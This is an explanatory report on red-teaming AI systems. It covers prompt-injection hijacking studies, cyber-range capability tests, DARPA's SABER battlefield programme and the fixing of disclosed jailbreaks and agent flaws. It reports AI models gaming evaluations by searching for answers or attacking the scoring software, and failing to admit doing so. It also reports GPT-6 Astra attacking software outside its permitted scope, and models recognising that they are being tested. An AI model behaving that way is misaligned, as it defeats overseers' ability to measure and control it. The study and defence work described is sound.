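In CAISI's hijacking study, for example, the agent ran on the version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, which was among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of tasks from a simulated office. They tested them on office tasks they had held back, and the strongest worked 81% of the time.

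The 11% is the rate for the best old attack, not an average of all the old ones. The model had not become weaker in the meantime, and the whole increase came from attackers who had studied their target.

Holding back some tasks was important because an attack can work on the tasks used to develop it and fail on others. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and workplace messaging settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the target's surroundings. The study covers only one model, which is now old, and the 81% figure doesn't show how current products would perform. But the study shows that a developer's report that few attacks from a public set succeed is weak evidence of security, so a buyer should ask whether anyone has tested the version on offer with attacks designed for it.

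Baselines for capability evaluations can change from one evaluation to the next. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate for the Anthropic model on expert hacking tasks. When UK AISI later compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Comparing GPT-5.5's 71.4% with the earlier 73% would wrongly rank Mythos Preview higher. Testers should compare models on the same tasks and with the same computing limits, since UK AISI has found that raising those limits changes the measured capability.

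A test can also become so easy that it no longer separates the best models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were already pushing the limits of UK AISI's set of short cyber tasks by May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

### UK AISI's tests on simulated networks

UK AISI runs longer tests of hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. These tests are capability evaluations because the model acts as the attacker. They follow the same steps as a security test, and their results depend just as heavily on the conditions.

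The range UK AISI used for Mythos Preview, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI did not specify which of Anthropic's safeguards, if any, were turned off. It concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

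Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete a task, but not how reliably. With three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65%. GPT-5.5 later completed the same cyber range in two of ten attempts, but the difference is too small to show which model was better.

UK AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It imitates a company that does sensitive research, and has stronger defences and no planted way in. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

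Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% lower confidence bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under the test conditions is about 78%.

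Those conditions favoured the attacker. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that UK AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not represent the public versions. The simulated company had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff to respond. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off for technical reasons, and that the software lacked the latest security updates.

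A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The models still had no passwords, but UK AISI had meant to test an attacker who starts outside and in effect tested one who was already partly inside. A trial run in which someone tried to skip the intended first step might have caught this.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* described the two models as far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may well be true, but UK AISI's Zero Energy report covers only the three OpenAI models, not Mythos Preview. The evidence that the two models outperform GPT-5.6 Sol is much stronger, because all three attacked the same network.

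### Models that cheat or recognise the test

A model can get the right answer by cheating. In UK AISI's hacking tasks, a model is supposed to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a particular system. Instead, it may search the internet for the solution or attack the software that runs the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model examined tried something like this at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4.

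These rates count attempts rather than successes, and the real rates may be higher because the monitoring software can miss some attempts. UK AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result and believes undetected cheating has not inflated its figures. Other evaluators have had more trouble with cheating, which significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Signs of cheating include a suspiciously quick solution and success on a task that should be impossible. Testers cannot rely on asking the model, because models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. UK AISI uses a second language model to search complete records of what the tested model did, and people then review them. CAISI has built similar tools. Testers should throw out a success that came from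 cheating and record the behaviour separately, because attacking the scoring system demonstrates a different ability from the one being tested.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, for example by following its rules more carefully than usual or deliberately doing badly at a dangerous task. Hiding the test is difficult. UK AISI once put an AI agent in an isolated environment and tried to conceal where it was, but the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of the human operators was.

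The problem limits UK AISI's tests of whether GPT-6 Astra would go beyond its instructions. During a simulated security exercise, Astra attacked software outside the permitted scope and carried the attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the filters that normally block such activity were off.

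UK AISI considers the model's awareness of the simulation the main limitation. That awareness might have made Astra more reckless, because nothing seemed real, or more careful, because someone seemed to be watching, and the 29.2% figure does not distinguish between the two. The instructions may also have contributed. Astra often asked for permission, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as permission. After UK AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clear, Astra still completed such attacks occasionally. These later attacks are more worrying because unclear instructions are a much weaker explanation for them.

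OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being tested limits its findings about Astra's behaviour. Testers can search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, remove the clues it mentions, and run the task again. If the behaviour changes, the first result was partly a reaction to the test. Unchanged behaviour doesn't rule out such a reaction, because the model may have found other clues.

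### Wording the result

Officials who read the findings may not know what a jailbreak is and will probably remember one sentence. "The model passed" is a bad sentence for them to remember because it leaves out who attacked the model and how hard they tried.

A capability result should start with what the model did and be worded as a minimum. A success proves that the model can do the task under the stated conditions, while a failure may only mean that the testers gave it too little time or poor tools. UK AISI's Zero Energy result could read:

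> With its cyber safeguards disabled, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of part of a simulated, well-protected company network in all 12 attempts, without human help. A typical attempt took 15 hours and cost $168. A setup error gave the model more internal access than we intended, and no security staff were defending the network. The model can therefore carry out at least this kind of attack once it has that access. We did not test whether it could get in from outside, evade a security team or succeed with its public safeguards on.

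Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up but warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He advised organisations to strengthen their defences immediately, since many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

A security result should name the exact product and what the attackers were trying to do. If they succeeded, it should give the harm first and the rate second. If they failed, it should avoid the word "secure". For the email assistant, it could read:

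> Four testers spent two weeks trying to make version 3.1 of the assistant, with all its normal safeguards on, forward confidential files by sending it emails. None of their 300 attempts worked. For attacks of the kinds they tried, the success rate is probably below 1% per attempt, but someone who could send many emails might still succeed. A more skilled attacker might find a method that the testers did not. We did not test attacks through attachments or calendar invitations.

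The official can then ask whether the assistant needs access to confidential files at all, or whether to test attachments for another week before staff start using the assistant.

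## Red-teaming a battlefield system

Testers can send an email assistant 300 malicious messages in an afternoon. A team attacking a driverless army vehicle may manage six runs a day, because after each run someone has to retrieve the vehicle, check it for damage and reset the course. The attacks also have to work outdoors, against a moving machine whose software the team may never have seen.

### Why laboratory attacks mislead

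Researchers who fool image recognisers in a laboratory usually choose the picture and have the model's weights. DARPA's solicitation for its battlefield red-team programme, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), lists factors these studies leave out, including weather, light, movement, distance and the difficulty of obtaining the weights.

Distance alone can defeat an attack that uses a printed pattern. Suppose a camera's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. A pattern one metre across fills about 330 of those pixels from 5 metres away, but only about eight from 200 metres, too few to capture its fine detail. At closer range, glare may wash out the pattern's colours, and the printer may not have reproduced them exactly. The camera's angle to the pattern also changes from frame to frame as the vehicle moves, and an attack that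 works in only one frame may just make the vehicle pause briefly.

Many military vehicles have more than one kind of sensor. A printed sheet that confuses an ordinary camera may have no effect on a thermal camera, or on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. When a bidder asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough, DARPA answered in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the red team would have to consider effects on several.

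People can also correct the errors that the attack causes. An operator who sees a lorry in the video may overrule software that reports an empty field, but may miss the error if they are watching four screens or have learned to trust the software. SABER will therefore assess how the attack affects the decisions of a human "on the loop", who supervises the machine and can step in.

DARPA treats the laboratory success rates as an upper bound on what the same attacks would achieve in the field. That is reasonable for attacks on the image recogniser, but a laboratory study can also make the whole system look too safe, because it leaves out attacks on the sensors, the data links and the data used for retraining. Bastian, SABER's manager, told SIGNAL Media (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*) that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*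 (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) similarly argues that tests of generative AI neglect how models, users and surroundings affect one another.

Poisoned training data is a particular problem for field tests. DARPA gives the example of an attacker who corrupts the data so that a vehicle performs badly in one kind of terrain but still does well on test ranges. A team that tested the vehicle only on its usual range would miss the flaw.

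### From GARD to SABER

According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers had shown by 2014 that someone who controls an AI system's input can manipulate the system. DARPA's earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), began around 2020 and concentrated on defences. Its contractors also worked on free software for attacking and defending models, including IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The software is useful to a researcher who has a copy of a model, but it cannot give a team access to a vehicle's computer or show whether a printed pattern will still fool the model in the rain.

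In his slides for bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) mentioned the toolbox but concluded that no adequate tools existed for red-teaming military AI in the field. The Pentagon also lacked procedures for combining attacks, a testing ground where a team could attack a system both physically and digitally, and guidelines for certifying the team.

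The Pentagon has an established sequence for testing cybersecurity. Testers first look for weaknesses with the owner's help, and later a red team attacks as an enemy would. For AI, Bastian's slides show only isolated searches for vulnerabilities and none of the later steps. SABER is meant to add those steps by building an AI red team that others can copy. DARPA's video about the programme, transcribed in Tech Briefs' *Meet SABER*, compares this team to the cyber red teams already working in industry and the Pentagon.

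The programme has a single 24-month phase with four stages. The first four months are for preparation. Two nine-month exercises follow, one against a ground vehicle and the other against a helicopter-like drone. Each exercise has four experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months, and each experiment lasts at least seven days. The last two months of the programme are for writing up the methods and handing them over.

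| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |
| Expected sensors | Ordinary and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar, radar | Ordinary camera, possibly a thermal one |
| Movement | Over land, on fairly predictable paths | In any direction through the air |
| What the red team tries to reduce | Average speed on the way to a destination | Share of reconnaissance or strike missions completed |
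| Location given to bidders for budgeting | Seattle | West Point, New York |

The two machines differ in most of the ways that affect an attack, and Bastian expects methods that work on both to transfer to new systems. This is plausible, but two machines are a small sample, and neither is a ship or a missile. SABER also covers only AI that interprets sensor data. DARPA has excluded language models, so the results will be little help to an agency that wants to test a military chatbot.

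### What the attackers know and may do

Under the solicitation of 12 March 2025, the red team would receive no passwords, model weights or hidden ways into the system before attacking. By 31 March DARPA had described a more varied plan. Its experiments will include "white-box" attacks, in which the team knows how the model works inside, and "black-box" attacks, in which it can normally see only the model's inputs and outputs. "Gray-box" access falls between the two, and "hidden-box" access is even more limited than black-box.

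Varying the red team's access helps the owner decide what to protect. If an attack slows the vehicle only when the team has the weights, the owner can focus on preventing their theft and on erasing them from captured vehicles. Keeping the weights secret does little to stop an attack that works without them.

The team can combine physical, AI, cyber and electronic attacks. For instance, it might break into a vehicle's computer, copy the model and use the copy to design an object that confuses the camera. Each step may look minor to the specialist who normally deals with it, even if the whole sequence stops the vehicle. The exercises will include a working system for retraining the AI, so the team can also test data poisoning. However, DARPA does not guarantee that the vehicle's owner will train on the poisoned data. The experiments will also examine whether attacks need to be hard to notice.

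Every attack must work through the AI. A team may alter the AI's input so that the vehicle steers the wrong way, but not take over the steering directly. DARPA has also ruled out cyber attacks on the owner's command posts. These limits keep the research focused on what is new. But they would be a mistake in a test that decides whether soldiers get the vehicle, because an enemy will use whichever method is easiest. For such a test, the agency should add an ordinary cyber red team and let the two teams work together.

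### How the contractors form one red team

DARPA planned to hire several contractors to develop attack techniques and one more to combine these into a toolkit, so no single company needs every skill. A company that only prints unusually glare-resistant materials could win a contract, and so could a group of computer hackers. The system's owner provides the machine, supports the tests and receives feedback afterwards, but there is no back-and-forth with the attackers, and improving the system's defences is outside the programme.

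A government team directs the attacks. Its members may come from national laboratories, university research centres that work for the Pentagon, and other government-funded research centres. They plan each exercise, turn the contractors' techniques into complete attack sequences, carry them out, and assess the results.

This gives the government team too much control over its own score. The solicitation acknowledges that the success score mainly measures that team's performance, yet the same team decides what happened on the range. An agency that copies SABER should have someone else score the runs, such as a test office with no stake in the result.

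DARPA requires participants in the exercises to hold at least a Secret clearance and expects the red-teaming to happen on site, which makes it hard to use a large crowd of attackers as public competitions do. Researchers without clearances may do some unclassified work between exercises, but they need DARPA's approval before publishing any of it.

In the longer term, Bastian wants an AI agent that takes information about a system and recommends which attacks the team should try. This could save time when the toolkit is large, but the agent would only recommend attacks the toolkit already contains.

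### How SABER measures success

DARPA calculates the red team's effectiveness, R, from three quantities:

R = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without attack, so a vehicle that slows from 20 to 15 kilometres an hour has a P of 0.75. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled to between zero and one. The three θ values are weights that add up to one, and DARPA can change them between the two exercises. A higher R is better for the attackers.

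In the first experiment of each exercise, the team uses existing tools to set a baseline. DARPA wants R to be 10% above the baseline in month 3, 20% above it in month 6 and 40% above it in month 9.

Including time and cost makes sense because commanders should worry more about an attack that one soldier can set up in ten minutes than about one that takes specialists six weeks. But it also means the score can rise when an attack has become no more effective. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for performance and 0.3 each for time and cost. An attack that leaves the vehicle at 80% of its normal speed, with time and cost both at 0.8, scores 1/0.80, or 1.25. If the team halves the time and cost, the score rises 43% to 1/0.56, or about 1.79. That exceeds the final target, although the vehicle's speed under attack hasn't changed.

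With the same weights, an attack that takes no time, costs nothing and has no effect would score 1/0.4, or 2.5, the best of the three. A heavier weight on performance makes this less likely, and DARPA intends the formula to reveal trade-offs between attacks, not to find a single best one. Still, the final report should give the loss of performance separately, because a commander cannot tell from R alone whether the vehicle reached its destination.

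Bastian's slides also list the drone's failure rate as the measure to use under attack. Dividing that rate by the drone's normal success rate would make R fall as the attack improved. The solicitation's definition avoids this problem by comparing the same measure with and without an attack.

The slides state the hypothesis that a red team with the newest tools can assess these systems better than one without those tools. A rising R would be weak evidence for this, because the team will attack the same type of vehicle for months and would probably improve with practice even if the new tools were useless. A second team with equal practice but only the old tools would show whether the new tools helped, but the public plan does not include one.

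### The contracts and the missing results

Three awards are public. Lockheed Martin has a contract worth up to $4,699,075 that runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) records 51 bids. GovernmentContracts.us' *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists a $3,888,370 award to BAE Systems. DARPA agreed to reimburse BAE's costs because the research was too uncertain to set a fixed price. Kitware (2026), a software research company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. It leads the development of physical attacks, with help from Scientific Systems Company, which specialises in autonomous systems.

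These contracts total about $12.6 million. There may be others, because Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that DARPA might award more. The company responsible for the combined toolkit does not seem to have been publicly identified.

No SABER exercises or results had been publicly reported by early December 2026. DARPA had expected to start in early November 2025, but the Lockheed Martin and BAE contracts date from 1 February 2026. If the 24 months began then, the ground vehicle experiments would fall in June, August and November 2026 and February 2027, so three of the four may already have taken place. The drone experiments would run from March to November 2027.

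The ground vehicle may come from RACER, another DARPA programme, which develops vehicles that drive themselves off-road. One bidder assumed so in a question to DARPA, and DARPA's answer did not correct the assumption. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a RACER demonstration at Fort Knox, Kentucky. Four vehicles, three of them carrying drones, searched for simulated enemies, and one fired a simulated rocket after a human approved it. The article does not mention any attack on the vehicles' AI, so the demonstration is not evidence of how the vehicles would cope with one.

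The public may never learn much about SABER's results. DARPA expects the work to reach the Secret level, and even the guide that explains what is classified is available only to eligible organisations. An agency planning its own exercise can copy the published design, but must do so without knowing whether it worked.

### An invented exercise, from planning to report

Suppose an army office is considering a driverless vehicle that carries supplies to units in the field. The manufacturer lends two, and a government red team has a test range for seven days.

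The office and the red team first agree on the mission. The vehicle must carry 500 kilograms of supplies over 6 kilometres of rough ground and arrive within 40 minutes. As in real use, a remote operator can take over if the vehicle gets stuck. A run succeeds if the supplies arrive on time, even if the operator took over, but the testers also record each takeover and the average speed. The manufacturer promises not to change the software during the week.

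The testers plan 20 runs without an attack and 20 with one, and draw lots for the order. Doing all the normal runs first would be easier, but then a storm during the attack runs could look like the effect of an attack. They don't tell the operator which runs include an attack, because an operator who expects one will watch the screen more closely.

The red team lists eight possible attacks and first drops five that would need equipment or inside knowledge the likely enemy probably lacks. It drops a sixth because the range has no permission for radio interference, and a seventh, data poisoning, because the manufacturer cannot retrain the model within the week. The remaining attack is to place objects beside the route that make the vehicle misjudge the ground ahead. The team knows which sensors the vehicle carries but does not have its software. It rehearses on a borrowed vehicle and then keeps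 the attack's design unchanged, so that all 20 attacked runs test the same thing.

A safety officer who belongs to neither side can stop the vehicle through a separate radio link, which the red team is not allowed to interfere with. Nobody stands near the route during a run, the vehicle carries no weapons, and its speed limit is 25 kilometres an hour. The safety officer also decides in advance how to count an interrupted run. A run counts as a failure if she has to stop the vehicle because the attack sent it towards a ditch, but the testers repeat the run if it was interrupted by a deer walking onto the course.

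The 40 runs take the whole week, at about six a day. Without an attack, 18 of 20 missions succeed. The other two fail because one vehicle gets stuck in mud and another mistakes tall grass for a wall. Under attack, 11 of 20 succeed. In five of the nine failures, the vehicle stops and the operator takes too long to work out why. In the other four, two vehicles take long detours, one heads for the ditch, and one has a loose cable.

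The manufacturer wants to remove the run with the loose cable. The office refuses, because the same fault could have occurred in a normal run and the parties did not agree beforehand to discard mechanical failures. The report will mention the cable so that readers can recalculate the results without that run.

On the last day, the red team meets the manufacturer's engineers. They review the video alongside the vehicle's records, which show what each sensor detected and when the software changed its decision. The engineers find a cause that the red team could not have identified from outside the vehicle. In three of the five runs where the vehicle stopped, the lidar correctly measured open ground, but the software gave more weight to the camera.

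The written report gives the software version, weather, route, attackers' knowledge and result of every run. It also gives the time and money the attack took. It lists the seven attacks the team did not try, because the office might otherwise assume that the vehicle had withstood them.

### What a commander may conclude

The success rate fell from 90% to 55%, a difference of 35 percentage points. To see how much of this could be luck, the testers calculate the standard error, which describes how much the difference would typically vary if they repeated the whole exercise:

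√(0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 20) ≈ 0.13

The approximate 95% interval is 35 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors (about 25 points), or roughly 9 to 60 points. This simple method is not very accurate with only 20 runs of each kind, and a method better suited to small samples gives about 7 to 57 points.

The commander may conclude that this attack probably reduces the vehicle's chance of delivering supplies on a route like this one. If the attack had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear only about 3% of the time. The best estimate is that the attack stops about one delivery in three, but it could stop only one in ten, or it could make the vehicle almost useless.

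This may be enough for a decision. A commander sending drinking water between two camps might accept the risk and keep a lorry in reserve, but one who has to get ammunition to a surrounded unit should find another way to deliver it.

The figures do not show how likely the enemy is to use the attack, which is for intelligence officers to judge. They also do not cover night runs, other routes or an operator with another month of practice. The vehicle's success rate in war may differ from 55%, because the enemy may combine this attack with others or shoot at the vehicle.

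Greater precision takes far more runs than most ranges can fit in, because halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many runs. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either side would take about 130 runs of each kind. At six runs a day, that is more than six weeks, and the manufacturer would probably want to update the software during that time.

Testers often make the problem worse by dividing the runs among several conditions. Suppose the red team had given itself four levels of knowledge about the vehicle, with five attacked runs at each. If three of the five succeeded at one level, the 95% interval for its success rate would be about 15% to 95%. With so few runs, it is usually better to use them all to test one realistic level of knowledge.

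The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Forty runs by two vehicles and one operator, on one route in one week, contain less information than 40 runs by different crews in different places. A slow operator, for example, would affect all the attacked runs, and the formula would not account for it.

Testers can learn more from each run by measuring something finer than success or failure. A vehicle that arrives in 39 minutes and one that arrives in 22 both count as successes, although the attack may have nearly defeated the slower one. SABER therefore sensibly measures the ground vehicle's average speed. Simulations can add thousands of cheap runs, but only for conditions the simulator reproduces well, and glare, mud and tired operators are difficult to simulate. Field runs can show whether the simulator's predictions are accurate.

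### Whether to keep a standing red team

The Pentagon could assemble a new red team for each system or keep a permanent one. Bastian wants SABER to lead to lasting red-teaming across the department, and DARPA hopes to pass its work to the Pentagon's operational test office, US Cyber Command and the office that manages army training systems. None of them appears to have publicly committed to paying for a team after SABER ends.

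The best argument for a permanent team is the mix of skills it needs. *AI Integrity* (2026), which proposes government red-team exercises at AI companies, notes that cyber red teams usually lack expertise in attacking machine learning, while AI specialists may not know how a foreign intelligence service gets into a network. A battlefield team also needs people who understand radio and optics. All these specialists have to learn to work together, and if the team breaks up after each test, the next team has to learn this again.

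A permanent team can also compare systems. If it attacks three makes of supply vehicle with the same methods, a buyer can see which resists best. If a different team tested each make, the results would partly reflect differences between the teams.

The $12.6 million in known contracts pays for research on two systems and does not cover the government team or the machines. Much of the money goes toward developing methods, so later tests should cost less. But test ranges, security clearances and specialists will stay expensive, and a team that tests one vehicle a year would be hard to justify. The expense is easier to justify if the army plans to buy hundreds of vehicles, since a weakness found after delivery would affect all of them.

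A permanent red team will accumulate a list of ways to defeat American equipment. The list has to be secret, so another manufacturer may unknowingly use a camera and software that the team has already defeated. A cleared official should be responsible for warning other programmes about weaknesses in parts they share. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the team's work, so an independent group with clearances should occasionally repeat one of its tests.

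The RACER vehicles can carry drones, guns or rockets, and each addition might change what the vehicle's AI has to do. New training data can create a weakness that was not there during the exercise, or remove one that was. These later changes can make the results of any single test out of date. This is a reason to prefer a standing team to a temporary one, because a standing team still has the equipment and people to repeat the most successful attacks after an update. It cannot repeat a week-long exercise for every small change, so the owner needs to tell it which changes affect the sensors or the AI.

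**Attacks the team did not think of.** As with language models, a run of failed attacks only puts an upper limit on how often similar attacks would succeed. Practice does not fully solve this, and people who have worked together for years may start to think alike. The clearance rules also keep out many of the researchers who invent new attacks. Some attacks are hard to test even when the team knows about them. *AI Integrity* says it is unclear how to red-team the poisoning of data used early in a model's training. A standing team should bring in outsiders for part of each exercise and let them choose their own attacks before they see the team's list.

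These objections are reasons to keep the team small and selective about what it tests. A university group on a one-year award is better value for testing six borrowed drones that the army may never buy. A standing team is worth the money for equipment that will be bought in large numbers and updated for years, especially if soldiers could die when its AI fails.

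## From a reported flaw to a tested fix

After a successful attack, the red team and the system's owner have to agree on what went wrong, repair it and test whether the repair works. Several companies have published accounts of doing this with commercial models, with far more detail about the flaws than about the retests.

### From private report to disclosure

The red team first reports the flaw privately, within the deadline in the agreement. The report should give the exact version and settings tested, the access the attack needed, and how many attempts succeeded and failed. Because the report also explains how to carry out the attack, the team should encrypt it and send it to named engineers.

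The developer then tries to reproduce the attack. This is harder than with most software because a language model can reply differently to the same prompt. If an attack works one time in ten, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time, and an engineer who stops there may wrongly conclude that the testers made a mistake. The engineer may also be testing a slightly different version of the model, or one with an extra filter switched on. Before closing a report as unreproducible, the developer should ask the testers to repeat the attack while its engineers watch.

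The next step is to rate the flaw's severity. Software engineers often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based mainly on how easily an attacker can exploit it and how badly it compromises a system's data or operation. This works for a flaw that lets a stranger take over an account, but it works badly for a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, because every computer involved is still running normally. A developer rating a jailbreak should ask how many dangerous questions it works on, how accurate the answers are, how much skill it takes to repeat, and whether monitoring would catch someone trying it. Anthropic is most concerned about jailbreaks that extract detailed, accurate answers to most of the questions in a dangerous field.

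A serious flaw may need two fixes, a quick one that stops the harm and a slower one that removes the cause. For example, the owner of an email assistant could stop it from opening attachments the evening a flaw is reported, then spend a week repairing the software that reads them.

The people who found the flaw should also do the retest, on the version that users will get. They should repeat the original attack often enough to rule out luck. That takes about five failures in a row if the attack used to work half the time, but about 150 if it worked one time in 50. They should then try variations, because the engineers may have blocked only the original wording, and run ordinary tasks to see whether the fix has broken anything. The developer can keep the attack and run it against every later version, in case the flaw comes back.

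The last decision is what to disclose. Many security researchers give a software company about 90 days to repair a flaw, then publish it, partly so users know why they should install the update. Chatbot users have nothing to install, so they gain less from the details. But other developers may have the same flaw without knowing it. The parties could warn those developers privately, then publish the type of flaw, the harm it could have caused and the result of the retest, but not the method of attack.

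### Choosing a repair

The table compares six kinds of fix. Its times are rough estimates for a product that runs on the developer's own computers.

| Fix | Speed | Side effects | How easily the flaw returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | Hours to weeks | May break a feature that relied on the faulty code | Rarely in the same place, though similar faults may exist elsewhere |
| Changed configuration | Minutes to days | May remove a useful function | Easily, if someone restores the old settings during an update |
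| Retrained filter | Days to weeks | May block more harmless requests | Fairly easily, through a disguise missing from the new training examples |
| Retrained model | Weeks to months | May change unrelated behaviour, so testers must repeat earlier tests | Fairly easily, through new wording or in the next model |
| Redesigned safeguard | Months | May cost more to run, slow replies and introduce new flaws | Less easily, if the new design deals with the whole type of attack |
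| Account enforcement | Minutes to days | May ban legitimate researchers | Very easily, because the flaw is still there for the next account |

A software patch can remove a fault completely. If a program doesn't check who is asking for a file, an engineer adds the check. A language model has no equivalent line of code to correct, so retraining a model or its filter usually makes an attack harder without making it impossible.

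Filters are a common way to fix a reported flaw because a developer can update one without changing the model. Anthropic uses fast filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen and slower, more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks afterwards. The slower filters may find an attack that the fast ones missed, which gives engineers new training examples, but only after the user has received the answer.

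Stricter filters also hinder legitimate work. According to The Next Web, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic exempts some users from these restrictions, which addresses this problem but makes those users' accounts worth stealing.

Banning an account is the fastest response to misuse but the weakest fix. The Next Web also reports that OpenAI banned the accounts behind some conversations about biology, and that outside experts judged the information in them dangerously accurate. A ban cannot take the information back, but it makes searching for new jailbreaks slower and riskier, since an attacker may lose several accounts before finding a jailbreak that works.

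### The two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's team understand how the product worked, and the team later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the two flaws could, in certain circumstances, have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in.

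CAISI's team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections would block an attack. With help from ChatGPT Agent itself, the team then found that it could get past those protections by adding agent hijacking. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI's engineers first believed the flaws were unexploitable, whereas OpenAI's post attributes that belief to CAISI. The post is probably right, since the article was summarising it. Either way, a developer that rated each flaw separately might have put both at the bottom of its list. A new flaw's severity rating should therefore be provisional until someone has tried combining the flaw with those already known.

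OpenAI could fix the flaws quickly partly because it ran the product on its own computers and the flaws were in conventional software. The attack also had several steps, so blocking any one of them would stop it. OpenAI did not need to solve agent hijacking in general, and nothing in its account suggests that it did. It did not say how many attempts the 50% figure was based on, and it reported no retest by CAISI, so the public evidence that the fix was quick is stronger than the evidence that it was thorough.

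### OpenAI's biological safeguards

In May 2025, UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, looking for universal jailbreaks. The testing covered ChatGPT Agent, released that July, and GPT-5, released in August, but was not tied to either launch.

OpenAI gave the team unusually deep access:

- prototypes of its safeguards that it had not released
- versions of its models without some of their restrictions
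- its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for misuse
- test setups in which it had switched off particular defences, including account bans

The two teams met roughly once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. OpenAI also built new test setups in response to the testers' findings. The testers produced more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product's software, change how it enforced its policies, and train its filters further.

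Some of the most useful findings came from testing the whole product. UK AISI found configuration flaws that could let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation, which a better filter would not have fixed. OpenAI fixed them by changing the configuration. It also used UK AISI's universal jailbreaks, some found by hand and others by automated attacks, to measure and improve its monitoring. However, good results against known attacks are weak evidence that the monitoring will catch new ones.

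According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, the testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after triggering many moderation flags. OpenAI argues that a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. This inference from the flags is plausible but untested, because account bans were off during the tests. An attacker could also spread the attempts over many accounts.

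UK AISI's work was one part of a larger effort. OpenAI says its biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns, with several outside partners. Without success rates from before and after UK AISI's work, outsiders cannot tell how much that work contributed to the improvement.

### The redesign of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic uses to detect and block jailbreaks. The name refers to the written rules, or constitution, that describe what the filters should allow and forbid. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found flaws before and after release.

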